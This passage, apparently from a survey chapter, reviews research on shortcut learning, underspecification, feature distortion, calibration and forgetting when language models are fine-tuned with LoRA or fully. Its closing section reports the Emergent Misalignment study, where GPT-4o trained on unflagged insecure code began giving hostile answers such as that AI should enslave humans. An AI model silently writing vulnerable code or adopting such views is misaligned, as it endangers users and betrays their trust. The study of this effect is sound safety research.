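McCoy and colleagues suspected that models learn the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis whose words all appear in it, and they built HANS, one of the adversarial test sets in the previous section, to test for this. The rule correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it wrongly predicts the same for "The actor was paid by the judge".

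The MNLI training set contains 2,158 pairs that fit the rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule's predictivity is 89%. A model that always followed the rule would get those 261 pairs wrong, which would lower its accuracy on the 392,702 training pairs by less than 0.07 percentage points. The pressure to learn the exceptions is even weaker than this suggests, because 133 of them have a negation only in the premise, and a model can classify those correctly using the negation shortcut.

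HANS consists of 30,000 pairs generated from templates. In every pair, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. In half of the pairs, the premise does not entail the hypothesis, so the rule's predictivity is 50%. HANS tests the general rule and two narrower forms, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit of it. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. The ranges below, in per cent, cover all three forms of the rule.

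| Model | MNLI | HANS, rule right | HANS, rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72 | 97–100 | 1–3 |
| ESIM (reads words in sequence) | 77 | 98–100 | 1–2 |
| SPINN (uses a parse tree) | 67 | 93–96 | 2–11 |
| BERT (pretrained) | 84 | 95–99 | 4–16 |

Random guessing would score 50% in both of the HANS columns, but these models answered "entailment" almost every time. The difficulty of the sentences does not explain this, because crowd workers got 76% right and did about equally well whether the rule was right or wrong. BERT probably had the ability it needed. It scored 0% when the hypothesis simply swapped the subject and object, but earlier work had shown that the same pretrained model does well on a grammar test that requires telling subjects from objects. Training on MNLI had done little to make it use that ability.

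### Two cues and one training set

In an invented example, a classifier must choose between two equally common labels, and each input contains two cues. The task cue points to the right label 80% of the time in every setting. The data cue points to the right label 95% of the time in the training data but 40% of the time in the test data. The cues are independent given the label, so 100 typical examples divide as follows:

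| Task cue | Data cue | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 76 | 32 |
| right | wrong | 4 | 48 |
| wrong | right | 19 | 8 |
| wrong | wrong | 1 | 12 |

With independent cues and equally common labels, the best classifier adds up the log-odds that each cue contributes:

task cue: log(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.39
data cue: log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94

The classifier always gives the data cue's answer because it weights that cue more heavily than the task cue. This is the correct policy on the training distribution, where the data cue is right in 19 of the 23 cases in which the cues conflict. The classifier's accuracy is 95% in training but 40% at test. A classifier that used only the task cue would have scored 80% in both.

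The classifier is the best possible one for its training distribution, so the failure does not come from overfitting or poor optimisation. Holding out part of the dataset doesn't reveal the problem, because the shortcut is equally present in both parts of the split. In the example, the held-out accuracy would also be 95%. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) points out this limit of held-out testing in a study of fake news and sarcasm detection, where text length was the shortcut.

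Suppose instead that the 95% cue stayed at 95% everywhere and the 80% cue fell to 40% at test. The training distribution would be the same, so any procedure that uses only the training data must make the same choice in both cases and will be wrong in one. Training loss on a single dataset therefore gives no basis for preferring the task cue, and training a module separately does not change this. Having few parameters does not help either, since a module with room for only one of the cues would lower its loss most by using the data cue.

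*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the same thing at the level of LoRA weights. A LoRA update is roughly proportional to a sum of gradients, one for each training example, and the paper assumes that each gradient splits into a part due to the shortcut and a part due to everything else:

ΔW ∝ Σ (gᵢˢ + gᵢᵀ)

The paper presents the split between features of the task and features of the data as an assumption. If it holds and most examples contain the shortcut, the features of the data add up along with the features of the task, and the module contains both. Removing the module then removes the skill along with the shortcut.

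Some direct evidence also suggests that small modules do not prevent models from relying on shortcut cues. *FiLoRA* (2026) removed such cues from the input and found that models adapted by full fine-tuning, LoRA or prompting alone all changed many of their answers. This measures how much the models depend on the cues, but not how accurate they are without them.

In the example, the data cue worked better than the task cue in training. Models also do worse under shift for reasons that can apply even when the data cue has no such advantage.

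### Equally accurate models that differ elsewhere

In a variation of the example, both cues are right 95% of the time in training, so a model can score 95% there by following either one. Which cue it follows may depend on chance factors such as its random starting weights. In the test data, the task cue is still right 95% of the time but the data cue is right only 40% of the time, so the model scores 95% if it follows the task cue and 40% if it follows the data cue.

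D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models with about the same accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from the case where the training data favour the wrong feature. That problem alone would give two identically trained models the same defects on new data, whereas an underspecified procedure gives them different defects.

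To test this on language, they took five copies of BERT Large that differed only in their random pretraining seed, and fine-tuned each on MNLI twenty times with different seeds. On MNLI's test set for familiar genres, all 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4%. Scores varied much more on HANS and on most of a second collection of tests, with misspellings, added negations and similar changes. The rank correlation between accuracy on MNLI and on HANS was 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.27, so choosing the model with the best validation score would not have found the one that relied least on the overlap rule. Scores on different stress tests were also mostly unrelated, except where two tests targeted the same weakness.

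The pretraining seed also mattered. Models fine-tuned from the same copy of BERT tended to resemble one another, so if a developer trains many modules on one base model, they may all inherit its accidental biases.

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test score describes one trained model, and that general claims require training with several seeds. So if a single modular system beats a single monolithic one on HANS by a few points, the difference could be of the same kind as the differences among their 100 models, which all had the same architecture and data. The same problem can arise within a library of modules, since modules with equal validation scores may behave quite differently when the inputs change.

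### Distorted features

Fine-tuning can also spoil features that the base model had already learned correctly, even if the training data contain no misleading cue at all. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain how this happens in a network with two linear layers:

f(x) = vᵀBx

The pretrained matrix B turns an input into features, and the output layer v, or *head*, combines them into a prediction. The head starts at zero or at random values. *Linear probing* freezes B and trains only v, while full fine-tuning trains both at once.

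For squared loss, the gradient with respect to B on one example is

−2(y − vᵀBx) · vxᵀ

The product vxᵀu is zero for any vector u orthogonal to x, so training leaves Bu unchanged if u is orthogonal to every training input. Training therefore changes the features of familiar inputs but not those of inputs in unfamiliar directions. The head adjusts to the changed features, but at test time it also has to work on the unchanged ones.

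An example with two input numbers shows the damage. Suppose the true answer is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has found the right feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The model predicts v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), so the correct v is 1. But x₂ is zero in all the training data, so any v, b₁ and b₂ with vb₁ = 1 fit it perfectly.

Linear probing leaves b₁ at 1, finds v = 1 and is right on every input. Full fine-tuning starts from v = 0 and changes v and b₁ together. The gradient for v is b₁ times some factor, and the gradient for b₁ is v times the same factor, so with very small steps v² − b₁² stays at its initial value of −1. Training ends with vb₁ = 1 and zero training error, which gives v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27, while b₂ is still 1. The model therefore predicts 0.79 instead of 1 for the input (0, 1). Stopping early would not have helped, because v rises from 0 to 0.79 and never reaches 1.

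The general theorem gives a lower bound that holds at every moment of fine-tuning. Slightly condensed, it is

√L_OOD ≥ √σ · (a·m − ε)

Here L_OOD is the expected squared error on the new inputs, and σ is positive if those inputs vary in every direction. The number a measures how far the pretrained features extend into directions missing from training, m grows with the distance between the initial head and the ideal one, and ε is the error in the pretrained features. When ε is large, the right-hand side is negative, so the theorem rules nothing out. The argument therefore concerns base models with good features, which fine-tuning can make worse.

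It also suggests a remedy, which is to train the head first and then fine-tune everything. In the small example the head is then already at 1, the training error is zero, and fine-tuning has nothing left to change. Kumar and colleagues prove that this works when the pretrained features are perfect. For imperfect features they have only experiments, on ten distribution shifts with these average accuracies:

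| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. Fine-tuning was better on the other two, where the new test set closely imitated the original, as expected from the theory. The direct check on the mechanism gave weaker support. In one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution inputs only about 13% further than those of out-of-distribution inputs, although training the head first reduced both movements to less than a tenth of their size.

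All ten shifts involve images, and the result may not fully apply to language models. The argument fits BERT well, because BERT needs a new head to become a classifier. A generative model that answers in words keeps its pretrained output layer, so the initial mismatch that the bound depends on may be much smaller. Still, a frozen base model addresses distortion more directly than it addresses any other cause in this section.

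### Features inherited from pretraining

Freezing the base model also preserves any flaws it has. Roh, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *LEVI* that much work on robust fine-tuning treats the pretrained features as sound and attributes errors only to the fine-tuning data. They use a linear model to show how errors from the two sources combine.

Suppose a model has weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ for features x₁, x₂ and x₃, where x₂ is a task feature and the other two are data features. After pretraining, w₁ is positive. In the fine-tuning data, x₁ is always zero and x₃ is correlated with the label. For each example, the gradient for a weight is the prediction error times the value of its feature, so the gradient for w₁ is always zero and fine-tuning doesn't change it. Fine-tuning does move w₃ away from zero, because using x₃ lowers the loss. The fine-tuned model therefore relies on both data features,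 and it can do worse under shift than either the base model or a model trained from scratch on the fine-tuning data.

Their example is a classifier that has to recognise ducks. Pretraining may have taught it to rely on the background, so that a pond suggests a duck, and fine-tuning on photographs of mostly white ducks teaches it to rely on colour. Roh and colleagues found the predicted pattern in a language model fine-tuned to recommend films and products. Across 20 distribution shifts, the fine-tuned model did worse than the same model before fine-tuning and worse than one trained from scratch.

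Clean fine-tuning data may not remove an inherited feature, but the lemma covers only the case where the feature is entirely absent from those data. If the feature were present but unrelated to the label, relying on it would produce errors, and training would push w₁ down. So fine-tuning on photographs without ponds leaves the model's reliance on ponds unchanged, while fine-tuning on photographs of many different animals by ponds should weaken it.

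In a modular system, the same reasoning applies to every module built on the same base model. A module can learn to cancel a feature inherited from the base only if its training data include examples where relying on that feature gives the wrong answer. If the modules' training data lack such examples, swapping one module for another will not remove the error.

### Larger and better pretrained models

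HANS dates from 2019, and BERT is tiny by today's standards. One could reasonably object that larger models with better pretraining no longer depend on such crude cues.

The best earlier evidence for this comes from *Mind the instructions* (Weber, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023), which compared fine-tuned RoBERTa models with LLaMA and Alpaca models of up to 65 billion parameters. The LLaMA and Alpaca models had no training on the task and saw only a few worked examples in the prompt. All the tests used the same adversarial items to keep the difficulty constant, and only the source of the training or prompt examples changed. RoBERTa did much worse when its examples came from the ordinary dataset, which contains misleading cues, than when they came from the adversarial one. The source of the examples made only a small difference to the prompted models, which were less accurate overall.

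Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, offer a clue to why pretraining might help. They used photographs of land birds and water birds in which the background usually matches the bird. A linear classifier could identify the type of bird with about 85% accuracy and the background with about 81% using features from an older image network. With features from DINOv2, a stronger pretrained network, it could identify the bird with about 95% accuracy and the background with about 65%. The better features made the task easier to learn and the background shortcut harder. When the researchers added a strong background signal to the DINOv2 features, models trained in the ordinary way were again not robust to it.

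More recent evidence is less favourable to the objection. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested eight large language models on inputs with whole classes of words removed or the word order changed. Earlier studies had found that fine-tuned models kept most of their accuracy on MNLI after such changes, even when people could hardly label what remained. All eight models showed the same shortcut pattern, including on new items they couldn't have memorised. The paper cautions that keeping the right answer on an altered input does not by itself prove either memorisation or understanding.

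*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models rely on links between a sentence's grammatical form and its subject area, so their performance drops when a familiar form appears in a different area. The paper calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4, both now superseded, speculative because outsiders can't confirm that those models were trained on the instruction data containing the correlation. It did not test reasoning models. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that stronger spurious correlations made fine-tuned models worse at recalling facts and at declining to answer questions about people they knew nothing about. Increasing model size from 100 million to a billion parameters did not help, but a billion parameters is still small, so this is weak evidence about the largest models.

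Better pretraining seems to reduce reliance on data features. In Boglioni and colleagues' work, the newer OLMo2 model also did better on HANS than OPT, though it still got a third of the items wrong. But the strongest result for the objection, from Weber and colleagues, concerns models that were not fine-tuned on the dataset in question. A module is fine-tuned on its dataset, so in this respect it resembles their RoBERTa models more than their prompted ones. Size alone doesn't resolve the two-cue example, because a larger model would also reach the lowest training loss by following the data cue. The question is still open for the newest reasoning models.

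### Information that separates the features

If one training set cannot distinguish the cues, the developer has to add something to it, most directly *counterexamples*, which are inputs on which the data cue is wrong. In the two-cue example, the best classifier switches to the task cue once the data cue's training accuracy falls below 80%. If the data cue always fails on the added examples and the task cue is still right on 80% of them, the additions have to make up about 16% of the enlarged dataset to cause this switch.

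McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs in the style of HANS to MNLI, half of them contradicting the overlap rule. By their counts, this lowered the rule's predictivity from 89% to about 53%. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100% in every category, and its accuracy on MNLI did not fall (84.4%, against 84.1% before). On a separate set of non-entailed pairs built around comparisons, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

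Counterexamples can also introduce a new data feature. When McCoy and colleagues left out passive sentences that entail their hypothesis but kept those that don't, BERT misclassified every example of the omitted kind. It had probably learned that a passive premise means "not entailed".

Another kind of information is a *label for the cue* itself, which records whether the data feature is present in each training example. A developer can then give more weight to the examples where the cue fails. In the two-cue example, giving each of these a weight of 19 makes the data cue right exactly half the time, so only the task cue is useful. Lamb and colleagues instead use such labels to train a model to follow instructions about which feature to use or ignore. The target is the right answer when the instruction is to ignore the data feature, and the answer suggested by that feature when the instruction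 is to focus on it.

Knowing the shortcut in advance helps considerably. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a method that used prior knowledge of the shortcuts in HANS, by training a second model to absorb them, scored 69.8% on HANS after training on MNLI. A method that had to find the shortcuts itself scored 62.3%. Its first step lowered the score from 59.0% to 56.6%, which the paper compares to Whac-A-Mole because suppressing one shortcut can bring out another. To reduce the need for prior knowledge, *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model propose surface patterns in the training texts and write a short piece of code for each that checks any input for the pattern. This makes labelling easier, but only for patterns that the language model proposes.

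Developers can also train on *several environments*, meaning datasets in which the data feature has different strengths. D'Amour and colleagues mention this approach as a way to look for relations that stay the same across settings. Suppose developers add a second training set in which the data cue is right 50% of the time, compared with 95% in the first. The task cue is right 80% of the time in both, so comparing the sets shows that the data cue is the unstable one. Pooling the sets is less reliable. If each set supplies half the data, the data cue is right 72.5% of the time overall and the classifier switches to the task cue. If the second set supplies only a tenth, the data cue is right 90.5% of the time and the classifier stays with it.

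This creates a difficulty for modular systems that train one module on each dataset. The first module would learn the data cue, and the second would learn the task cue. Neither module's training would reveal the first module's mistake, because training them separately prevents the comparison that could have exposed it.

Even comparing environments fails when they all share the same cue. MNLI covers ten genres, yet McCoy and colleagues suspected that exceptions to the overlap rule were rare in all of them because of how crowd workers write hypotheses. They expected any inference dataset collected that way to have the same gap.

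## Whether freezing the base model preserves robustness

In the simplest form of the modular proposal, a developer freezes the base model, trains one small module for the task, and expects the result to do better on unfamiliar inputs than a fully fine-tuned model. The reasoning is that pretraining on a wide range of text gives the base model general knowledge, which later training cannot damage if it leaves the base weights unchanged. Image experiments by Kumar and colleagues give the idea some support, since models usually did better under shift with only the output layer trained than with full fine-tuning.

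### Early evidence for freezing

The 2021 paper *Prefix-Tuning* introduced a method that freezes every weight of the base model and puts a short series of trainable vectors in front of the input at each layer. The model processes these vectors as if they came from earlier words. The paper trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to turn tables of facts into sentences. The training tables covered nine categories of subject, and the test also included five new ones. The scores below are in BLEU, which measures overlap with reference sentences.

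| Base model | What training changed | Familiar categories | New categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | All weights | 64.2 | 27.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Top two layers | 53.6 | 18.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Adapters (3% of parameters) | 60.4 | 48.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Prefix (0.1%) | 62.9 | 45.6 |
| GPT-2 Large | All weights | 65.3 | 43.1 |
| GPT-2 Large | Prefix (0.1%) | 63.4 | 47.7 |

With GPT-2 Medium, prefix-tuning scored 1.3 points lower than full fine-tuning on familiar categories and almost 18 points higher on new ones. Its advantage on new categories fell to 4.6 points with the larger model, mainly because full fine-tuning improved. Training only the top two layers also leaves most of the model frozen, yet it gave the worst score in both columns, so the benefit can't come only from how many weights stay fixed. The gain was smaller in summarisation. On ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap,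 a model trained on news articles and tested on sports articles scored 31.5 with a prefix and 30.3 with full fine-tuning. The researchers thought that preserving the base weights helped, but left the reason open.

*Prompt tuning*, from the same year, adds trainable vectors only at the input. Its developers trained T5, a Google model, on SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and then tested it on six other question-answering datasets without further training. These are the F1 scores:

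| Test set | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 94.9 | 94.8 | −0.1 |
| TextbookQA (school science) | 54.3 | 66.8 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ (medical articles) | 77.9 | 79.1 | +1.2 |
| RACE (English exams) | 59.8 | 60.7 | +0.9 |
| RE (generated questions) | 88.4 | 88.8 | +0.4 |
| DuoRC (film plots) | 68.9 | 67.7 | −1.2 |
| DROP (Wikipedia) | 68.9 | 67.1 | −1.8 |

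This is a cleaner comparison than the one with GPT-2, because the two methods did equally well in-distribution. Prompt tuning scored 2.0 points higher on average across the six shifted sets. Without TextbookQA, the average difference is −0.1, so the whole advantage comes from that dataset. In a second test, on recognising paraphrases, prompt tuning was 3.2 points more accurate when the model was trained on questions from Quora and tested on sentences from the news. In the opposite direction, its accuracy was half a point higher but its F1 was 1.2 points lower.

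The developers suggested that a model with frozen weights is less able to memorise particular words and spurious correlations. This may be true of correlations that take many parameters to store, but it is less convincing for a simple shortcut that a very small module could learn, such as the data cue in the two-cue example.

### Fifteen shifts in question answering

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger test, of more than 350 models with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. Except for the models given no examples, every model learned the task from SQuAD, through either training or examples in its prompt. The researchers then tested the models on fifteen other datasets, with questions about sources including Reddit posts, Amazon reviews, *New York Times* articles, medical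 papers, film plots and English exams from China.

For each model, they compared the F1 score on SQuAD with the average over the other fifteen sets, and measured effective robustness against a trend fitted to the fully fine-tuned models. They plotted the scores on a logit scale, log(p / (1 − p)), on which the relation between them is close to a straight line. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95%, which halves the remaining errors, covers almost four times the distance of a rise from 50% to 55%.

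Nearly all models did worse on the shifted sets than on SQuAD. Models trained with either of the two kinds of adapter tested, prefix-tuning and LoRA, were not noticeably more or less robust than fully fine-tuned models. This was true both for models that marked the answer in the passage using a new output layer and for models that wrote the answer out as text. An adapter model and a fully fine-tuned model with the same SQuAD score should therefore have about the same average score on the other datasets. Two training methods designed to improve robustness, RXF and FreeLB, made no noticeable difference either.

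Architecture made little difference. Models that process the whole text at once, models that process it from left to right and models that combine the two designs all followed the same trend when they used the new output layer, although their pretraining data differed. Among fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models, size was not strongly correlated with effective robustness. A larger model could still be more accurate on the shifted sets, but only by about as much as its higher SQuAD score would predict.

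The amount of task training did matter. Models that answered with no examples, or with only a few in the prompt, were well above the trend. The best model on SQuAD, which was fully fine-tuned, beat the best prompted model by more than ten points there, but the two did about equally well on the shifted sets. GPT models fine-tuned to write out answers improved on SQuAD as the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024, but their effective robustness declined. Both results, like Weber and colleagues' comparison of prompted and fine-tuned models, are consistent with the view that a model specialises because it fits the training dataset, regardless of which weights are trained.

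These findings contradict the early results less directly than they may seem to. TextbookQA was one of the fifteen sets, and a gain of 12.5 points on one set adds only 0.8 points to the average, which would be hard to see on a scatter plot of 350 models. The study did not include input-only prompt tuning or tasks such as writing sentences from tables. It also used only SQuAD for training and mostly one run per fine-tuned model. The study is good evidence against a large, general benefit from freezing, but freezing may still help on particular tasks and datasets.

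Freezing doesn't protect a model against deliberately altered text either, which is a different problem from natural shift. In an example from *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification* (Yang and Liu, 2022), changing one letter of the word "remember" changed a prefix-tuned model's classification of a text from positive to negative.

### Frozen weights and changed features

Freezing the base model may not do much to preserve robustness, because an adapter or a LoRA module works inside the network and changes the features that the later frozen layers produce. Training only the output layer leaves those features unchanged.

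In one respect, LoRA can even change a model more than full fine-tuning does. By the reasoning of Kumar and colleagues, fully fine-tuning a weight matrix W with plain gradient descent leaves Wu unchanged for any vector u orthogonal to every training input to W, whereas LoRA can change the matrix's output for u.

In a LoRA module, B starts at zero and A starts at random values. Let x be a training input to the matrix and δ the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The gradient for A, Bᵀδxᵀ, gives zero when multiplied by u, so Au keeps its random starting value throughout training. But B moves away from zero, so the module's contribution BAu generally becomes non-zero. This changes the output for u by an amount that depends on A's random start, and training includes no example that would check whether the change is right.

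A system can lose accuracy on inputs unlike its training data even when its base weights are frozen. Suppose the base model computes x₁ + x₂, the new task requires 1.5x₁ + x₂, and x₂ is zero in all the training data. Full fine-tuning of the two weights raises the first to 1.5 and leaves the second at 1, which happens to be correct. A rank-one LoRA module keeps the base weights at (1, 1) and adds s · (a₁, a₂) to them. If s starts at 0 and (a₁, a₂) starts at (0.5, −0.4), training with very small steps ends at s ≈ 0.62 and a₁ ≈ 0.80, which gives the right first weight. But a₂ is still −0.4, so the second weight falls from 1 to about 0.75, and the system gives wrong outputs whenever x₂ is not zero.

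This calculation shows that freezing W places no limit on what the module does to inputs unlike its training data. It doesn't predict how large the effect will be, because in a real network few directions are completely absent from the training inputs, and developers usually initialize A with small values.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A model that cannot answer an unfamiliar input correctly might still recognise that the input is unfamiliar. In *Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, Cho, Park and colleagues (2023) tested this ability in models that classify user requests. One model learned 150 kinds of request in ten areas of life, and the unfamiliar inputs were requests that fit none of these kinds. For a harder test, the researchers split 77 kinds of banking request into two groups, trained a model on one and used the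 other as the unfamiliar inputs.

The classifier gives each possible label a number f, and the researchers combined these numbers into a score, log Σ exp(f). The score tends to be high when at least one label fits the input well. They report the *AUROC*, which is the probability that a random familiar input gets a higher score than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%. The results below are percentages for GPT-J, their largest model, which has about six billion parameters. The ranges cover modules of three sizes, between 0.1% and 1% of the model's parameters.

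| What training changed | General requests | Banking requests |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 91.9 | 89.1 |
| All weights | 98.4 | 93.7 |
| LoRA | 97.8–98.5 | 94.7–95.8 |
| Adapters | 96.8–98.5 | 95.4–95.8 |
| Prefix | 97.9–98.6 | 94.0–94.9 |

All nine modules beat full fine-tuning on banking requests, by 0.3 to 2.1 points, and four of them did on general requests. The advantage was not consistent across base models. With GPT-Neo, a smaller model, prefix-tuning scored between 81% and 90% on banking requests, compared with 92.5% for full fine-tuning. Training only the output layer preserves the pretrained features best, but it was the worst method for GPT-J on both tests.

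These results measure how well a classifier detects unfamiliar inputs, which is a different ability from labeling them correctly. In Cho and colleagues' tests, none of the classifier's labels fit the unfamiliar requests, so the only correct response was to reject them. A classifier trained on hotel reviews, however, does have a correct label for a restaurant review. If it represents both kinds of review in the same way, it may label restaurant reviews very well yet be unable to tell that they are unfamiliar, while another classifier might detect every restaurant review and still mislabel half of them. A higher AUROC helps a system that can refuse a request or pass it on, but it doesn't make the answers to unfamiliar inputs more accurate.

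### Confidence on distant subjects

A model can also signal trouble by reporting low confidence. Researchers measure how well confidence matches accuracy by sorting a model's answers into groups by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. ECE stands for *expected calibration error*, and a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero.

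In *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA modules for a three-billion-parameter Llama model on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They tested the modules on two similar question sets, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, and on college-level chemistry, physics, biology, computer science and mathematics. All figures are percentages.

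| | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | College subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary LoRA | 81.6 | 79.4 | 70.1 | 42.1 |
| Accuracy, variational LoRA | 83.1 | 81.1 | 71.9 | 41.8 |
| Calibration error, ordinary LoRA | 16.3 | 18.0 | 26.6 | 34.2 |
| Calibration error, variational LoRA | 7.6 | 8.8 | 14.9 | 12.0 |

If the ordinary module was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, or about 98% on OpenBookQA and 76% on the college subjects. Its confidence would then have fallen by 22 points while its accuracy fell by almost 40. On the same assumption, the variational module's average confidence on the college subjects was about 54%, much closer to its accuracy of 42%.

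*Variational* training replaces each single parameter value with a normal distribution, which has a mean and a variance. Instead of minimising the loss ℓ(θ) at one setting θ of the module's parameters, it looks for a distribution q that minimises

E_q[ℓ(θ)] + (1/λ) · KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the average loss over modules drawn from q. The second keeps q close to a broad starting distribution p, and λ sets the balance between the two. Cong and colleagues also removed the 10% of parameters with the highest variance. To answer a question, they drew ten modules from q and averaged their predictions. If the ten predictions differ on an unfamiliar question, their average is less confident than most of the individual predictions.

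Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, used a different probabilistic method on a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, again trained on OpenBookQA. Ordinary LoRA had a calibration error of 9.8% on OpenBookQA and between 34.2% and 38.4% on four distant subjects (computer science, engineering, law and health). Their method reduced the error to 5.7% on OpenBookQA and to between 11.1% and 20.4% on the distant subjects. It was more accurate than ordinary LoRA in computer science and health, about as accurate in law and less accurate in engineering (37.5% against 41.2%).

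*Temperature scaling*, a much simpler correction, gave a large part of this improvement. It divides all of a trained model's scores by one number, which lowers the model's confidence without changing how it ranks the answers. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, it reduced the calibration error on the distant subjects to between 16.1% and 22.7%, and it did better than their own method on engineering. So a model's calibration can improve considerably without its answers becoming more accurate.

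Lin and colleagues note that pretrained models are usually fairly well calibrated but tend to become overconfident when fine-tuned on a narrow domain. Good calibration is therefore a general property of the base model that freezing does not preserve once a module is active. But neither paper's main comparison under shift includes a fully fine-tuned model, so these figures don't establish whether LoRA is more or less overconfident than full fine-tuning.

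### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Freezing the base model may protect its general knowledge partly by reducing forgetting. The best-known evidence for this is *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024), which trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on programming and mathematics. LoRA usually improved the model less than full fine-tuning did, but the model kept more of its earlier performance on tests of common sense and science. The model may have forgotten less with LoRA only because it learned less.

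*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared RoBERTa models trained to equal accuracy on six classification tasks. LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning to the models' ability to predict text like their pretraining data. But with some other choices of learning rate and scaling factor α, models trained with LoRA forgot more than fully fine-tuned ones, at nearly the same task accuracy.

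They trace the difference to the structure of the weight matrices. *Singular value decomposition* writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction v, produces one output direction u and has a strength σ. After full fine-tuning, the strongest parts closely resembled those of the pretrained matrix. After LoRA, some of the strongest parts pointed in directions unlike any in the original, and Shuttleworth and colleagues call these *intruder dimensions*. Formally, a direction y in the tuned matrix is an intruder if its cosine similarity to every pretrained direction xᵢ is below a threshold ε:

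maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

In Llama 2 models, these intruders appeared in modules of rank up to at least 256. A mathematics module of rank 2048 had none and looked much like full fine-tuning.

To test whether the intruders caused forgetting, the researchers weakened them after training. The model then predicted pretraining text much better and lost very little accuracy on its new task. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the suspected cause directly. It also means that some of what a LoRA module adds helps little with its own task and is harmful elsewhere.

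The learning rate may explain much of the remaining disagreement between studies. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) points out that Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA and full fine-tuning only at the learning rate that was best for learning the task. The paper reproduces their result under that restriction, but reports that full fine-tuning learns less and forgets less at lower learning rates, and that some fully fine-tuned checkpoint always beat LoRA on both measures. Comparing the methods at a single learning rate therefore can't show which offers the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. These experiments used the same optimiser for fine-tuning as for pretraining, which the paper argues reduces forgetting in itself. LoRA may also be harder to tune, since *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that its results depend more on the learning rate than those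 of full fine-tuning do.

Other recent results on LoRA are mixed. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on official clinical guidelines and measured forgetting on five unrelated benchmarks. Scores fell by an average of 6.0 points with LoRA and 4.7 with full fine-tuning, and the model also learned the guidelines less well with LoRA. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five other parameter-efficient methods and found that LoRA caused the least forgetting in nine of twelve settings. In one of the exceptions, with a small module on a Qwen model, LoRA caused the most forgetting because its selected learning rate was unusually high.

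The conflict is sharper when a model learns several tasks in succession. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT forgot 19.9% with full fine-tuning and only 0.6% with LoRA. But full fine-tuning still had the higher final average accuracy, at 64.5% against 59.5%, so LoRA's better retention didn't make up for learning less. In Shuttleworth and colleagues' sequential experiment, however, LoRA models tended to forget more of the earlier tasks than fully fine-tuned models did, as intruder dimensions accumulated. A system that keeps a separate module for each task and uses one at a time avoids this forgetting.

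Whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning thus depends on the learning rate, scaling factor, rank and task. However, these studies mostly measure forgetting, not accuracy on new data for the module's own task.

### Narrow training and broad changes in behaviour

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues describe a side effect of fine-tuning that is much more serious than a loss of benchmark accuracy. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives code with a security flaw, without any warning. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers call this broad change after narrow training *emergent misalignment*.

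Training on secure code didn't have this effect, so fine-tuning on code isn't enough to cause it. Training on the same insecure code also didn't have this effect when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The insecure code was identical with and without that request, so the model must have picked up something about the situation in which it gave the code, and this carried over to other subjects.

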